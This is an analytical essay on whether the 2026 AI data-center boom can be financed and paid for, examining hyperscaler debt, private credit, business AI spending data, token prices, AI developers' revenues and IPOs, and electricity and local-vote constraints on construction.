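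Oracle was already an exception. S&P rated it BBB−, one step above junk, and its bonds already traded like junk. Its debt was close to four times its equity. Its operating cash covered only 57% of its $55.7 billion in capex, leaving free cash flow of −$23.7 billion. In July the cost of insuring its debt against default reached a record, about $212,000 a year for $10 million of bonds, according to Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* (2026). Traders were wondering how cheap Chinese AI models would affect profits from renting out computing power, a concern close to Dowd's argument about open-weight models.

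### Six firms offer to lend to Nvidia's customers

In August, Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR announced a plan to raise $500 billion to lend to companies that buy Nvidia's chips. Nvidia would introduce customers to the lenders. Blackstone joined two months after its private credit fund restricted withdrawals.

The firms presented chips as a new kind of collateral. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said customers could transfer its chips among themselves and use them for many kinds of work, and that software updates extended the chips' lives. If a borrower failed, the lender could presumably take the chips and rent them to someone else. The strong rental market for older chips later in the year supports this, at least while the shortage lasts.

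Critics took the plan as a sign that ordinary lenders had become unwilling to lend. Nvidia itself said customers had been struggling to find financing. IEEE ComSoc's *Huge Risks for the proposed $500B AI Investments*, a blog post researched with an AI tool, argues that borrowers with proven cash flows and durable collateral would not need a special consortium. It calls the plan vendor financing because Nvidia would help customers borrow money to spend on its chips. There was already some evidence of a bottleneck in May, when FXStreet (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that banks were trying to pass on parts of their large data center loans, and that one loan linked to Oracle had taken more than six months to distribute.

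Which reading is right depends largely on who loses money if a customer defaults. Huang said the lenders would "independently underwrite" the loans, meaning they would judge the risks themselves. If they also bear the losses, they have a strong reason to turn away weak borrowers, and Nvidia is only introducing borrowers to lenders. If Nvidia guarantees the loans, it is taking the same risk that Lucent and Nortel took. The announcement did not specify who would bear the losses. The firms had signed memorandums of understanding, which do not commit them to lend, and the $500 billion was a multi-year target.

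The plan partly supports Dowd. Smaller builders did have trouble borrowing, as he had said. But some of the largest private credit managers were planning to lend more to AI, at least on paper, only weeks after he had described their industry as paused.

### CoreWeave and higher interest rates in October

The next scare involved CoreWeave, which rents out computing power and depends heavily on debt. Ma reported that its shares fell sharply in October and the cost of insuring its debt surged. The Iran war and high oil prices had pushed bond yields to their highest in more than 20 years, and the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates again.

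The data center in the earlier example shows why this matters more to some builders than to others. At 6% interest, the developer's owners kept $73 million of the rent each year after paying their lenders. At 7%, they would keep $12 million. At 7.5%, the loan payments would exceed the rent by about $20 million, and nobody would build it unless the tenant agreed to pay more. The calculation applies to new projects and loans that need refinancing, because payments on existing fixed-rate loans don't change.

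Higher interest rates would barely affect the hyperscalers. An extra percentage point on all the debt they were expected to sell in 2026 would cost $2.5 billion a year, about half a percent of the five companies' expected profits.

Dan Greenhaus, a strategist at Solus Alternative Asset Management, saw CoreWeave as a special case, "the riskier of the riskier" bets on the boom. He pointed out that the stock market had reached new highs after every earlier warning sign. But he did not expect every AI company to keep borrowing as rates rose, and he did not know whether rates had already reached the breaking point or would have to rise another quarter or half of a percentage point.

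CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, told staff that the company's backlog was more than enough to support its debts, but that depends on whether the customers who signed the contracts can pay. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that CoreWeave did not need a financial rescue and that its cost of capital was falling. Nvidia owns shares in CoreWeave and sells it chips, so Huang was not a neutral judge.

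### Lending by December

Private credit was recovering by late autumn. *Private credit demand holds firm, but investors are growing cautious* (Randall, 2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence survey that found steady demand, although investors had become more cautious about spreads and about individual investors' money. In mid-November an industry analyst wrote that "the dust is beginning to settle" (quoted in Kelly, 2026, *After a tough year, are private credit funds and BDCs in line*). Investors still could not count on withdrawing their money on demand, and on 30 November Kilgour was urging funds to be more open about when they could.

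Oracle was in a worse position. By 10 November, Real Investment Advice was reporting that Oracle had sold shares at a low price because its opportunities to borrow were narrowing. This matches what Dowd predicted, but only at one company, and Oracle still found the money. Goldman expected hyperscaler borrowing to peak in 2027, so lenders had not yet been asked for the largest sums.

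## Whether customers will pay enough for AI

Lenders will be repaid only if customers pay to use the data centers. In July, Dowd claimed that business demand was "cracking," citing companies' limits on AI use and complaints from Palantir's Alex Karp.

### Karp's complaint and Palantir's interest

On CNBC on 1 July, Karp called businesses "livid" because they were "paying for tokens that create no value", according to SiliconANGLE's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp doesn’t hold back in interview* (2026). His evidence, as Axios' *The revolt against U.S. AI labs* (2026) reported, was what chief executives had told him in private, so nobody else can check it.

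Karp also gains if businesses believe him. Palantir doesn't train leading AI models, but it competes with OpenAI and Anthropic to supply the platform through which companies and governments use them. The interview was supposed to be about Palantir's partnership with Nvidia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp claims AI companies are stealing customers' data*. The two companies had just announced joint work on open models for American government agencies, PC Gamer reports, so Karp was criticizing products while selling an alternative to them. He also said he had never seen anything like Anthropic's success, which would be hard to explain if its customers got nothing for their money.

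### Companies that limited AI use

Dowd was right that companies were setting limits. Uber overspent its AI budget early in the year and capped each employee at $1,500 a month per AI coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). But the cap is generous: the programmer Simon Willison (2026) calculated that an engineer with two such tools could still spend $36,000 a year, about 11% of the median pay package for an Uber engineer in the United States.

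Some of the spending that companies cut was waste. Landymore (2026) reported in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* that Amazon and Meta had ranked employees by how many tokens they used, and that both later dropped the rankings. Meta employees had AI agents do hours of research just to climb the rankings.

Huang, Brookhart and Patel (2026) talked to more than 50 companies for *TokenBudgeting*, from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Most capped each employee's AI spending, at amounts ranging from $250 a month at an aerospace manufacturer to about $2,000 at Workday and Stripe. At many of the companies, though, most employees spent far less than the cap. The three concluded on 30 June that AI budgets were safe for the rest of the year, and that OpenAI and Anthropic would keep adding revenue from developers and businesses at the same pace. That was too optimistic, at least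 for Anthropic. Its revenue rose by $6.8 billion in the second quarter but by only $5.4 billion in the third, according to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026), an investor's analysis of the company's listing documents.

In a September survey of 1,500 IT leaders and decision-makers, commissioned by the data software company Cloudera, 89% of organizations had scaled back or redesigned their AI plans because of token costs, as Kelly (2026) reported in *‘AI’s price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise’*. But the 89% combines two different responses, and a company that redesigns its plans around a cheaper model may go on to use more AI. Among respondents in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, more named governance as a barrier (75%) than the cost of tokens and of running models (45%), according to Tredger (2026) in *Rising token costs and governance force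 AI adoption strategy rethink*.

Executives' intentions are also a poor guide to what their companies spend. In July, most senior leaders surveyed by the accounting firm EY were reconsidering their approach because of token costs (McWilliams, *EY Survey*, 2026). Yet most organizations would need several business days or longer to pause AI use that had gone over its limit, according to Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026).

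### What businesses spent after July

Ramp, a corporate card issuer, tracks payments by more than 85,000 American businesses. Its data show a sharp slowdown that began around the time Dowd was writing. Among the 1% of businesses that spend the most on AI, the median monthly bill per employee was $9,873 in July, fell 13% in August and recovered to $9,568 in September. By October it was about $10,200, and total AI spending by businesses had reached a new peak (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*).

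Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) acknowledges that engineers' summer holidays may explain part of the August drop. Ramp also revises these figures heavily, raising July's from about $7,400 to $8,000, so a change in any single month deserves little weight.

The slow growth since then is harder to dismiss. Total spending rose 1.65% in October, or 22% a year if that pace continued, while hyperscalers were roughly doubling their capex in 2026. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's chief economist, told Fortune (2026) in September that he saw a "crack in the AI thesis" but not the bursting of a bubble. That description fits the autumn too. Dowd was right that growth was slowing, but customers' spending is still at a record.

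Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm and an investor in Anthropic, reports much higher growth. Its *2026* (2026) puts business spending on AI at $177 billion, more than four times the year before. The two sources can both be right, because a comparison of whole years includes the very rapid growth of early 2026, before the slowdown.

Most of the money still comes from engineering teams. They accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department, though their spending was below its summer high. The share from customer service and support grew from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, but Kharazian expects those teams to choose cheaper models.

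Businesses' token use falls sharply at weekends, just like their other card spending, and weekend use is not catching up with weekday use, according to *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026). It should be catching up if AI agents increasingly work around the clock without human direction, as many investors also assume. Autonomous agents could still produce a second wave of demand, but at the end of November it had not begun among Ramp's customers, who tend to adopt technology early.

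### How a bill rises while the price falls

The average price that businesses on Ramp paid for a million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in September. A company using 10 billion tokens a month would pay $11,500 a month at the March price and $6,800 at the September price.

| | Tokens a month | Price per million | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 10 billion | $1.15 | $11,500 |
| September, same use | 10 billion | $0.68 | $6,800 |
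| September, double the use | 20 billion | $0.68 | $13,600 |

The price fell 41%, but the company that doubled its use pays 18% more. Any increase in use above 69% raises the bill. A company can easily reach that increase when it moves from chatbots, which answer a question once, to agents, which read files, write code and check their own work for hours. This is how more than half of businesses could report much higher AI costs than they had expected in a year of price cuts (Cawley, 2026, *Over half of businesses admit they're facing significantly higher AI costs*).

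The average price also falls when customers switch to cheaper models, even if developers don't change their list prices. In the summer, some businesses made a standard model the default for all staff, and the most advanced models' share of tokens on Ramp dropped from 53% to 45% in about a month. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also cut or froze their prices within six weeks that summer, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*.

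This was a sudden change. YipitData, which tracks large companies' use of AI through cloud services, found that prices had fallen only 6% from January through May.

In October the average token price on Ramp fell by another 21%. If spending on tokens grew in line with total AI spending, businesses used about 29% more tokens than in September but spent less than 2% more on them. The higher usage helps companies that rent out servers by the hour, provided the AI developers renting them can still pay.

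### What the MIT study measured

*The GenAI Divide* (2025), the MIT study that Roberts criticized in August, found that 95% of pilot projects had no measurable effect on profit and attributed this to organizational problems, according to his summary in Advisor Perspectives. Companies built tools they could have bought, and used them in marketing when the back office offered better returns. About 90% of workers in the survey used personal AI tools at work, although only 40% of companies had an official subscription. Pilot results would not include any benefit from those personal tools.

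A buyer can also gain from AI without earning a measurable profit from it. Suppose a company pays an AI developer $1 million for tools that save its employees $1.5 million worth of time. If the company keeps the same staff and sells no more than before, its profit falls by $1 million and the project looks like a failure, but the developer still receives the $1 million in revenue.

A buyer that never sees a profit from AI will eventually cut its AI budget. *AI isn't having much of an effect on company profits* (Hale, 2026) reported in October that bosses were facing more questions about why they should pay for AI. But the study did not deter buyers in the short run. In the Atlanta Fed's March survey (2026), firms planned a clear increase in AI spending for the year, and Anthropic's quarterly revenue then rose from $4.7 billion to $17.0 billion by the third quarter.

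### Two customers behind much of the cloud growth

The cloud divisions have more revenue than the AI developers. Microsoft's Azure took in $100 billion in the fiscal year that ended in June, Amazon's AWS sells about $170 billion a year, and Google Cloud's revenue was $24.8 billion in the second quarter. None of the three companies regularly publishes how much of this revenue comes from AI.

Ed Zitron argues in *The AI Demand Bubble*, an article in his technology newsletter, that most AI demand comes from two customers, OpenAI and Anthropic. He collected bank analysts' estimates.

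| Cloud | Bank | Estimated share from OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Barclays | 73% of AI revenue in 2026 |
| Amazon | UBS | 59% of AI revenue in 2026 |
| Google | UBS | 28% of all cloud revenue in 2026, 49% in 2027 |
| Microsoft | Wells Fargo | 23% of Azure revenue in fiscal 2026, 35% in fiscal 2027 |

The few figures the companies have disclosed are compatible with this. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that 90% of the company's cloud revenue came from customers other than OpenAI and Anthropic, but Microsoft's definition of cloud revenue includes Office subscriptions and part of LinkedIn. If the two developers paid Azure $23 billion, as Wells Fargo's estimate implies, they could easily account for 23% of Azure's revenue and only 10% of the wider total.

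The same two customers account for at least $238 billion of Amazon's $496 billion backlog, and for at least $1 trillion of the combined $2.3 trillion backlog at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Zitron is less reliable on when the money is due. He expects Google to earn about 22% of its backlog within 24 months, but Alphabet expects just over half, according to its filing.

Zitron's own numbers don't support his suggestion that Google Cloud's growth could stall without OpenAI and Anthropic. He applies UBS's percentages to the average revenue forecast, which leaves $76.5 billion from all other customers in 2026 and $89.1 billion in 2027, an increase of 16%. Google's growth would still depend heavily on the two developers, which would supply about 81% of the increase in its cloud revenue.

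The danger depends on whether the two companies can pay. Zitron wrote in the summer that neither could without constant new investment. Anthropic's later results are better than he expected. The banks estimate that its 2026 bills from Google and Amazon will total about $36 billion, while its revenue for the year will be about $50 billion if the fourth quarter merely matches the third. Revenue from customers could therefore cover those two bills, though Anthropic may still lose money because it also has to pay other suppliers and its staff.

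Anthropic's bills at Google and Amazon are estimated to rise to about $101 billion in 2027, while its revenue, at its third-quarter rate, is $68 billion a year. It would need about 50% more revenue just to pay these two suppliers. The $81.3 billion it raised by listing its shares in November would cover the difference for about two years.

Zitron's worry applies more to OpenAI. The company expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026 and, by his account, projects $750 billion over the following three and a half years. Roberts cited reports that OpenAI would lose about $14 billion in 2026.

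OpenAI and Anthropic in turn depend on a small group of customers. Just 1% of the businesses on Ramp provide 80% of the revenue that the two companies receive from Ramp's customers, and many of these businesses are startups that rely on venture capital. If investors stopped funding startups, Anthropic's revenue would fall, and then Google Cloud's would too. The exact percentage is probably different outside Ramp, but Anthropic warns in its listing documents that lower demand from its largest customers could hurt its business.

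### When suppliers fund their customers

Circular financing is part of the cloud business too, because some of the money that OpenAI and Anthropic pay cloud companies came from the cloud companies themselves. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends all of it on renting the company's servers. The cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue but has received no new cash. It has paid to run the servers and owns shares in the developer, which may or may not prove valuable.

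Amazon's investment in OpenAI fits this pattern most closely. Amazon has put in $50 billion, more than the $44 billion that Barclays expects OpenAI to spend at AWS from 2026 through 2028. Google's relationship with Anthropic is less circular. Google invested $10 billion over seven months and may add up to $30 billion, but UBS's percentages imply that Anthropic will pay Google about $22 billion in 2026 alone. Most of that payment has to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors.

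Chip sales can also be circular. Nvidia invests in OpenAI, OpenAI rents servers from Oracle, and Oracle buys chips from Nvidia. UBS put the OpenAI arrangement at up to 13% of Nvidia's projected 2026 revenue, so losing it would hurt Nvidia but not ruin it. The greater danger is that circular deals tend to fail together, because a fall in AI share prices would leave every supplier with less to invest in its customers.

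### From Kimi K3 to lower prices

Dowd's argument about Kimi K3 starts with lower prices at OpenAI and Anthropic and ends with less capex.

Prices did fall soon after he wrote. In March OpenAI had launched GPT-5.4 at $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. By 30 July it was selling GPT-5.6 Luna, which matched the older model's best benchmark score, for $0.20 and $1.20, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* (2026). Luna's input price was less than half the $0.435 that China's DeepSeek charged for the larger version of its V4 model.

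It is less clear that Chinese models caused the cuts. Few American businesses had switched to them. Ramp found that 6.4% of businesses that pay for AI used platforms that offer open-weight models, and some of them used the platforms for other models. In June, 96.4% of the platforms' users also paid OpenAI or Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026).

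But a company may keep most of its customers by cutting its prices. Ramp had earlier taken the lack of broad price cuts as a sign that American developers were not losing much business, but the developers made such cuts within weeks. Ramp's data also miss some use of Chinese models. The coding company Cursor built a model on Kimi 2.5, so a business that pays Cursor may be using Chinese technology without being counted in the 6.4%. American competitors added to the pressure. The share of businesses paying Elon Musk's SpaceXAI rose by 2.2 percentage points in October, to 6.3%.

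The most advanced models still cost far more than the cheapest ones. One benchmark task cost $0.03 on DeepSeek V4 Flash and $3.15 on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to GTMnow's *The Token Price Collapse (And Why AI Costs Still Increase)*. Many customers paid the higher price anyway. In October the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for 69.5% of spending on Ramp, up from 67.7% in September.

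Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, argues that the model with the most expensive tokens can be the cheapest to use if it needs fewer of them. A job that takes 100,000 tokens on a model priced at $15 per million would cost $1.50. The same job would cost $2 on a model priced at $1 per million if it took two million tokens. Token prices alone therefore exaggerate the threat from cheap models, although this does not explain GTMnow's example, which already compares the cost of a whole task.

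### Slower revenue growth and the two listings

The next step in Dowd's argument is that revenue growth slows, and Anthropic's results partly support this. Its revenue was still growing fast in the third quarter, but the increase was $1.44 billion smaller than in the second. ZeroHedge estimated from the listing documents that price cuts had an effect of about $600 million, which would explain roughly 40% of the difference. Heavy users adding less new work in August and September could explain much of the rest.

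Dowd's forecast that both listings would probably slip into 2027 was half right. Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 in the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Investors bought the shares despite slower growth and cheap competitors. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that they closed 17% above the offer price on a day when American stock indexes hit seven-month lows.

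OpenAI did postpone its IPO, but Dowd hardly predicted this. *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles Advisers* (PYMNTS, 2026) had reported in June, weeks before Dowd's essay, that the IPO might be delayed to 2027. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) attributed the possible delay to unstable technology shares and chief executive Sam Altman's wish for a $1 trillion valuation. By September there were also safety fears, according to *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026).

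Later news was closer to what Dowd had in mind. By 1 December OpenAI had moved its listing to the first half of 2027 and was trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had wanted $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors were less interested than it had hoped, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). The lower valuation was still above the figure Altman had been holding out for in June.

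The claim that weaker AI developers will lead to lower capex is the least secure part of the bearish argument, because lower prices also increase use. Businesses on the platforms that offer open-weight models spent a median of $248 per employee on AI in June, 21% more than in May and about 23 times as much as the typical business that pays for AI. Cheaper models seem to have let these businesses do more with AI, as Ramp concluded, and the extra work still needs servers. Lower prices threaten capex mainly if OpenAI and Anthropic earn too little per token to pay for those servers and investors stop making up the difference.

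### How much revenue the data centers need

Zitron estimates that the $1 trillion of chips Nvidia expected to sell through 2027 would need $435 billion of revenue a year. He compares this with the $304 billion of AI revenue that analysts forecast for Amazon, Google and Microsoft in fiscal 2027. But the gap between the two figures means little, because Meta, Oracle, CoreWeave and others also buy Nvidia's chips and have revenue of their own.

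A better test is to compare the three companies' revenue with their own spending. By Zitron's count, they had spent $994 billion on capex during the AI boom by mid-2026. Suppose half went on servers and half on buildings and other equipment that lasts 20 years, investors want a return of 10% a year, and running costs take 40% of revenue. Every $100 of servers must then earn $23 a year after running costs if the servers last six years, or $40 if they last three. Every $100 of buildings and other equipment must earn $12 a year.

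The second row of the table adds $606 billion, roughly another year of capex at the three companies' current plans.

| Capex to recover ($bn) | Yearly revenue needed, six-year servers ($bn) | Yearly revenue needed, three-year servers ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| 994 | 287 | 430 |
| 1,600 | 463 | 693 |

The forecast $304 billion is just enough to pay for what the companies had spent by mid-2026 if servers last six years, but falls well short if they last only three, as Burry believes. The revenue requirement is somewhat too high, because the $994 billion includes Amazon's warehouses and other spending unrelated to AI. However, about $197 billion of the forecast revenue is supposed to come from OpenAI and Anthropic.

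The investor Bob Elliott (2026) is more pessimistic. In *The Shit Returns Coming on All This AI Capex*, he wrote that AI revenue had recently been growing by 100% a year, and that even a decent return on all the planned capex would require that rate to rise over the next five years. This requirement looks too strict. American AI companies took in about $100 billion in 2025, and doubling that every year would produce $3.2 trillion in 2030. LPL expects the four largest hyperscalers to spend $4 trillion on capex between 2025 and 2030. On the assumptions above, with six-year servers, that spending would require about $1.2 trillion a year in revenue, which AI companies would reach by 2030 if they grew about 63% a year. Anthropic was growing far faster than that in 2026, but total AI spending by businesses on Ramp was growing at only about a third of that pace in October.

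## Whether electricity shortages end the boom or prolong it

A data center without electricity earns nothing, even if it has customers, financing and all its chips. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has spoken of chips "sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", according to AlgeriaTech. Dowd cited the power shortage as one reason to expect a slowdown, while Roberts used it to argue that there was no glut.

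### Why a finished data center can stand idle

Before a large data center can open, a utility must connect it to the grid and find enough power for it. The builder also needs transformers, which lower the grid's voltage to a level the equipment can use, and switchgear, which controls and protects the circuits. Most of this requires permits, and the data center cannot open until the slowest step is finished.

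Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020* gives the switchgear range below and cites a 2025 survey by the energy research firm Wood Mackenzie for the transformer times. The construction time comes from Business Report's *The US data center boom isn't dying*. The wait for the grid comes from SemiAnalysis's *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), which examines what delays real projects.

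| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Construction, from land clearing to completion | 18 months |
| Switchgear | 45–80 weeks |
| Large power transformer | 128 weeks |
| Transformer for a power plant | 144 weeks |
| Grid connection in several large cities | 7–10 years |

A builder who ordered a transformer when land clearing began would finish the building almost a year before the transformer arrived. Experienced companies therefore order electrical equipment long before construction and pay deposits to hold their place in the queue.

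Many builders now avoid the grid by generating electricity on site, but they still need permits and fuel. Oracle and the developer STACK planned to run a campus in New Mexico on gas turbines. State regulators found that the turbines could emit up to twice the requested limit of nitrogen oxide, and in April 2026 Oracle switched to cleaner fuel cells. The fuel cells also need gas, and the pipeline for it had no approved route. The state had refused to let the pipeline cross state land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the capacity in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect first power in 2029.

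Waiting for electricity costs a company most when its chips have already arrived. The $60 million cluster from the discussion of depreciation earned $30 million in its first year and a third less each year after that, for a total of $82 million over six years. If it sat unplugged for the first year while rents fell on the same schedule, it would earn only $52 million by the end of year six, less than the $60 million it cost. Rents for some older chips rose in 2026, so for those chips a delay that year mostly postponed the income. A company can also buy its chips later, which delays its capex too.

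### One shortage and two conclusions

Dowd wrote that scarce power and tight credit would together produce a "slower, more expensive buildout" than optimists assume. Costs have risen, but not by enough to stop a profitable company from building. Introl cites an average construction cost of $11.3 million per megawatt, up 6% in a year, and at least $20 million for data centers designed for AI. At $20 million per megawatt, a 100-megawatt data center costs $2 billion, and each year it waits for power adds $120 million in interest at 6%. A 6% rise in construction costs and a one-year wait would together raise its cost by about 12%, reducing a return of 19%, the cautious estimate for Alphabet above, to about 17%.

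Roberts argued on Real Investment Advice in September that the bears were predicting a glut when the limit on growth was "the opposite of a glut". He reasoned that the industry has a shortage if the grid is holding back data centers and customers are not leaving.

Both men can be right, because a shortage delays chipmakers' orders but benefits the owners of working data centers. Microsoft's results for July to September fit this pattern. *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the company's capex was $45.2 billion, below its forecast of more than $50 billion. Yet Azure's growth sped up from 43% to 48%. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, credited engineers who had freed up existing computing power and said prices for tokens from high-quality models had been better than expected, according to 凤凰网's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026).

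### How much capacity is late

Analysts measure data centers by the power they can draw. One gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts, is about what the city of Orlando uses, according to an analyst at S&P Global.

A widely repeated estimate is that only 84 of 157 announced gigawatts of American data center capacity will open by 2030. Phillips, in *Wall Street’s $800 Billion AI Data Center Bet Is Showing Cracks*, took it from a podcast and presented it as a bad sign for AI shares. The estimate comes from *Data center power* (2026) by McDonald, an analyst at the asset manager Janus Henderson, who drew almost the opposite conclusion, that investors should worry about too little capacity, not too much. He checked 259 projects totaling 157.4 GW for signed grid agreements or secured on-site power, and for physical progress such as site work or equipment orders. He expected 84.7 GW to open by 2030.

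Even under McDonald's reduced estimate, US data center capacity would more than double from the 62.2 GW that S&P Global reported for March 2026. S&P Global's own projection for 2030 implies a similar addition of about 90 GW.

Roberts also wrote that more than 60% of the capacity planned for 2027 was not yet under construction. This matches an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate, which TechSpot reports as more than 25 GW scheduled and less than 10 GW under construction. Another version, in CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026), has 6.3 of 21.5 GW under construction, leaving 71% not started. IIR Energy later counted about 20 of 37 GW (54%) that had not begun land clearing by 4 August, according to Business Report.

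Roberts's figure was therefore somewhat high by September, but most projects that had not started by August will not be finished in 2027 if they take the usual 18 months. The data firm SynMax expects completions in the low 20s of gigawatts that year, close to McDonald's 24.9 GW.

Much of the data center capacity reported as late was never likely to open on time. In a statement published by Utility Dive (2026), Sightline said 30–50% of the world's capacity due in 2026 would probably be late, with only about 5 GW of 16 GW under construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues object that such counts include projects with no customer, permits or equipment on order. Using satellite data, they counted more than 5 GW under construction in the United States for the two largest hyperscalers alone. Over six months, they changed their forecast of capacity at the hyperscalers' own North American data centers at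 the end of 2026 by only about 1%.

SemiAnalysis sells that forecast, so it has a reason to belittle cheaper ones. But Sightline's 5 GW also looks low given that Microsoft alone added about a gigawatt in the second quarter of 2026, according to Fierce Network's *Microsoft Azure crosses $100B mark as growth hits four-year high*.

Requests for power are even less reliable than announcements. In April the Texas grid operator was assessing more than 410 GW of requests from large users, mostly data centers, compared with a record peak demand in the state of about 85 GW. Filings slowed after Texas began asking applicants to prove they controlled a site and pay at least $100,000 for a study.

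Delays remain common. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) forecast that only 50–60% of the capacity due in the following one to two years would open on time. It also forecast that data centers' demand for power would rise from 31 GW in 2025 to 66 GW in 2027.

### The $80 billion of Azure orders

Roberts wrote that Microsoft had about $80 billion of Azure orders it could not fill for lack of electricity, which is his most striking number and the one with the weakest source. He credited Introl, a company that installs data center equipment. Introl attributes the figure to a Microsoft disclosure, but its footnote leads to estimates of hyperscaler capital spending by the research firm CreditSights.

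Microsoft had used the same number for its planned infrastructure spending. In February 2025 it repeated its plan to spend over $80 billion that fiscal year, Fortune (2025) reported. Someone may have confused the two figures. Microsoft's published backlog, $678 billion in July 2026, covers all its contracted business and does not separate out the part waiting for power.

Roberts's argument did not depend on the number. In *Microsoft*, Foley (2026) told customers in July to expect cloud capacity shortages to continue, and Hood said in October that demand still exceeded supply.

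### When the shortage could become a glut

Roberts conceded that the bears had a strong reply. If the industry builds two or three years' worth of power supply, he wrote, "today's shortage becomes tomorrow's oversupply". He called this a question for 2028, not 2026.

Suppose customers want another 20 GW each year and builders plan that much, but half of each year's projects open a year late. In year 4, the delays end and growth in demand halves.

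| Year | New demand (GW) | Capacity opened (GW) | Position at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 10 GW short |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 10 GW short |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 10 GW short |
| 4 | 10 | 30 | 10 GW too much |

Builders would have had 10 GW of surplus capacity in year 4 even if every project had opened on time. But the delays kept data centers full and rents high until the year before the surplus, which gave builders good reason to keep ordering.

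McDonald expects new capacity to peak in 2027 and then fall to about 15 GW a year in 2028 and 2029, because transformers and skilled workers will still be scarce. If he is right, a sudden wave of new capacity in 2028 is less likely. But if more of the 2027 projects slip, the peak will move toward 2028.

Roberts was too relaxed about the date. At the average lead time, a transformer ordered when he wrote, in September 2026, would arrive in early 2029. Companies placing such orders and the people who buy their shares are already betting on demand in 2029.

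### Voters reject data centers

Local opposition can delay a project even when power is available. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that they went against data centers in all but one. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity bills and local control among voters' concerns, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) also lists pollution.

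Ohio had 21 of the measures. Five towns there, including Granville and Piqua, banned data centers outright. Four others banned those using more than 25 megawatts, which rules out every hyperscale project under Sightline's definition of more than 50 megawatts.

In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues dismissed local construction freezes as mostly covering places where nobody was building. Maine's governor had vetoed a statewide ban, for example, but developers had planned less than 5 megawatts there. That argument is weaker for Ohio and Illinois, which each have more than 200 operating data centers. But developers can often avoid a town's ban by building in the next town.

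A statewide freeze would be much harder to avoid, especially in Texas, which the property firm JLL expects to become the world's largest data center market by 2030. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship in November, had urged her opponent to halt new projects until the legislature could pass restrictions. The state's new senator, James Talarico, wants to end a state sales tax exemption worth a projected $3.3 billion. In Ohio, 71% of respondents to an October poll favored a temporary ban on new data centers.

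### Delays have mostly postponed or moved spending

Microsoft gave the clearest example of postponed capex in October, when it cut its 2026 forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion. 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026) reported that some computing capacity Microsoft was buying from other companies had slipped into the first half of 2027. According to 钛媒体's *微软CFO：预计2027财年下半年资本支出将加速增长，全年资本支出约为1700亿美元*, Microsoft CFO Hood expected spending to exceed $50 billion in the next quarter and to grow faster in the first half of 2027, partly because of the late deliveries. The cut was less than 1% of the more than $700 billion that the four largest spenders planned for the year (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*).

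Other spending has moved to on-site generation and less crowded regions. McDonald expects on-site generation to supply about 43% of the capacity opening in 2026 and 2027. Capacity under construction in Northern Virginia fell 29% in 2025, according to figures from the property firm CBRE that Introl cites. CBRE's national total also fell, by 5.7% to 5.99 GW, but JLL counted 6.5 GW under construction in Texas alone. CBRE's total must leave out much of the boom, so it is poor evidence that construction shrank.

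Some delays have causes other than electricity. IREN, one of the smaller cloud companies that supply Microsoft, moved a revenue target from the end of 2026 to January or February 2027 and blamed a customer's design change and suppliers' schedules, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026). In November, Bloomberg and CNBC reported that Microsoft was reviewing its relationships with these smaller cloud companies but had not decided which to stop using. If Microsoft drops some of them without replacing their capacity, part of the postponed spending will never happen.

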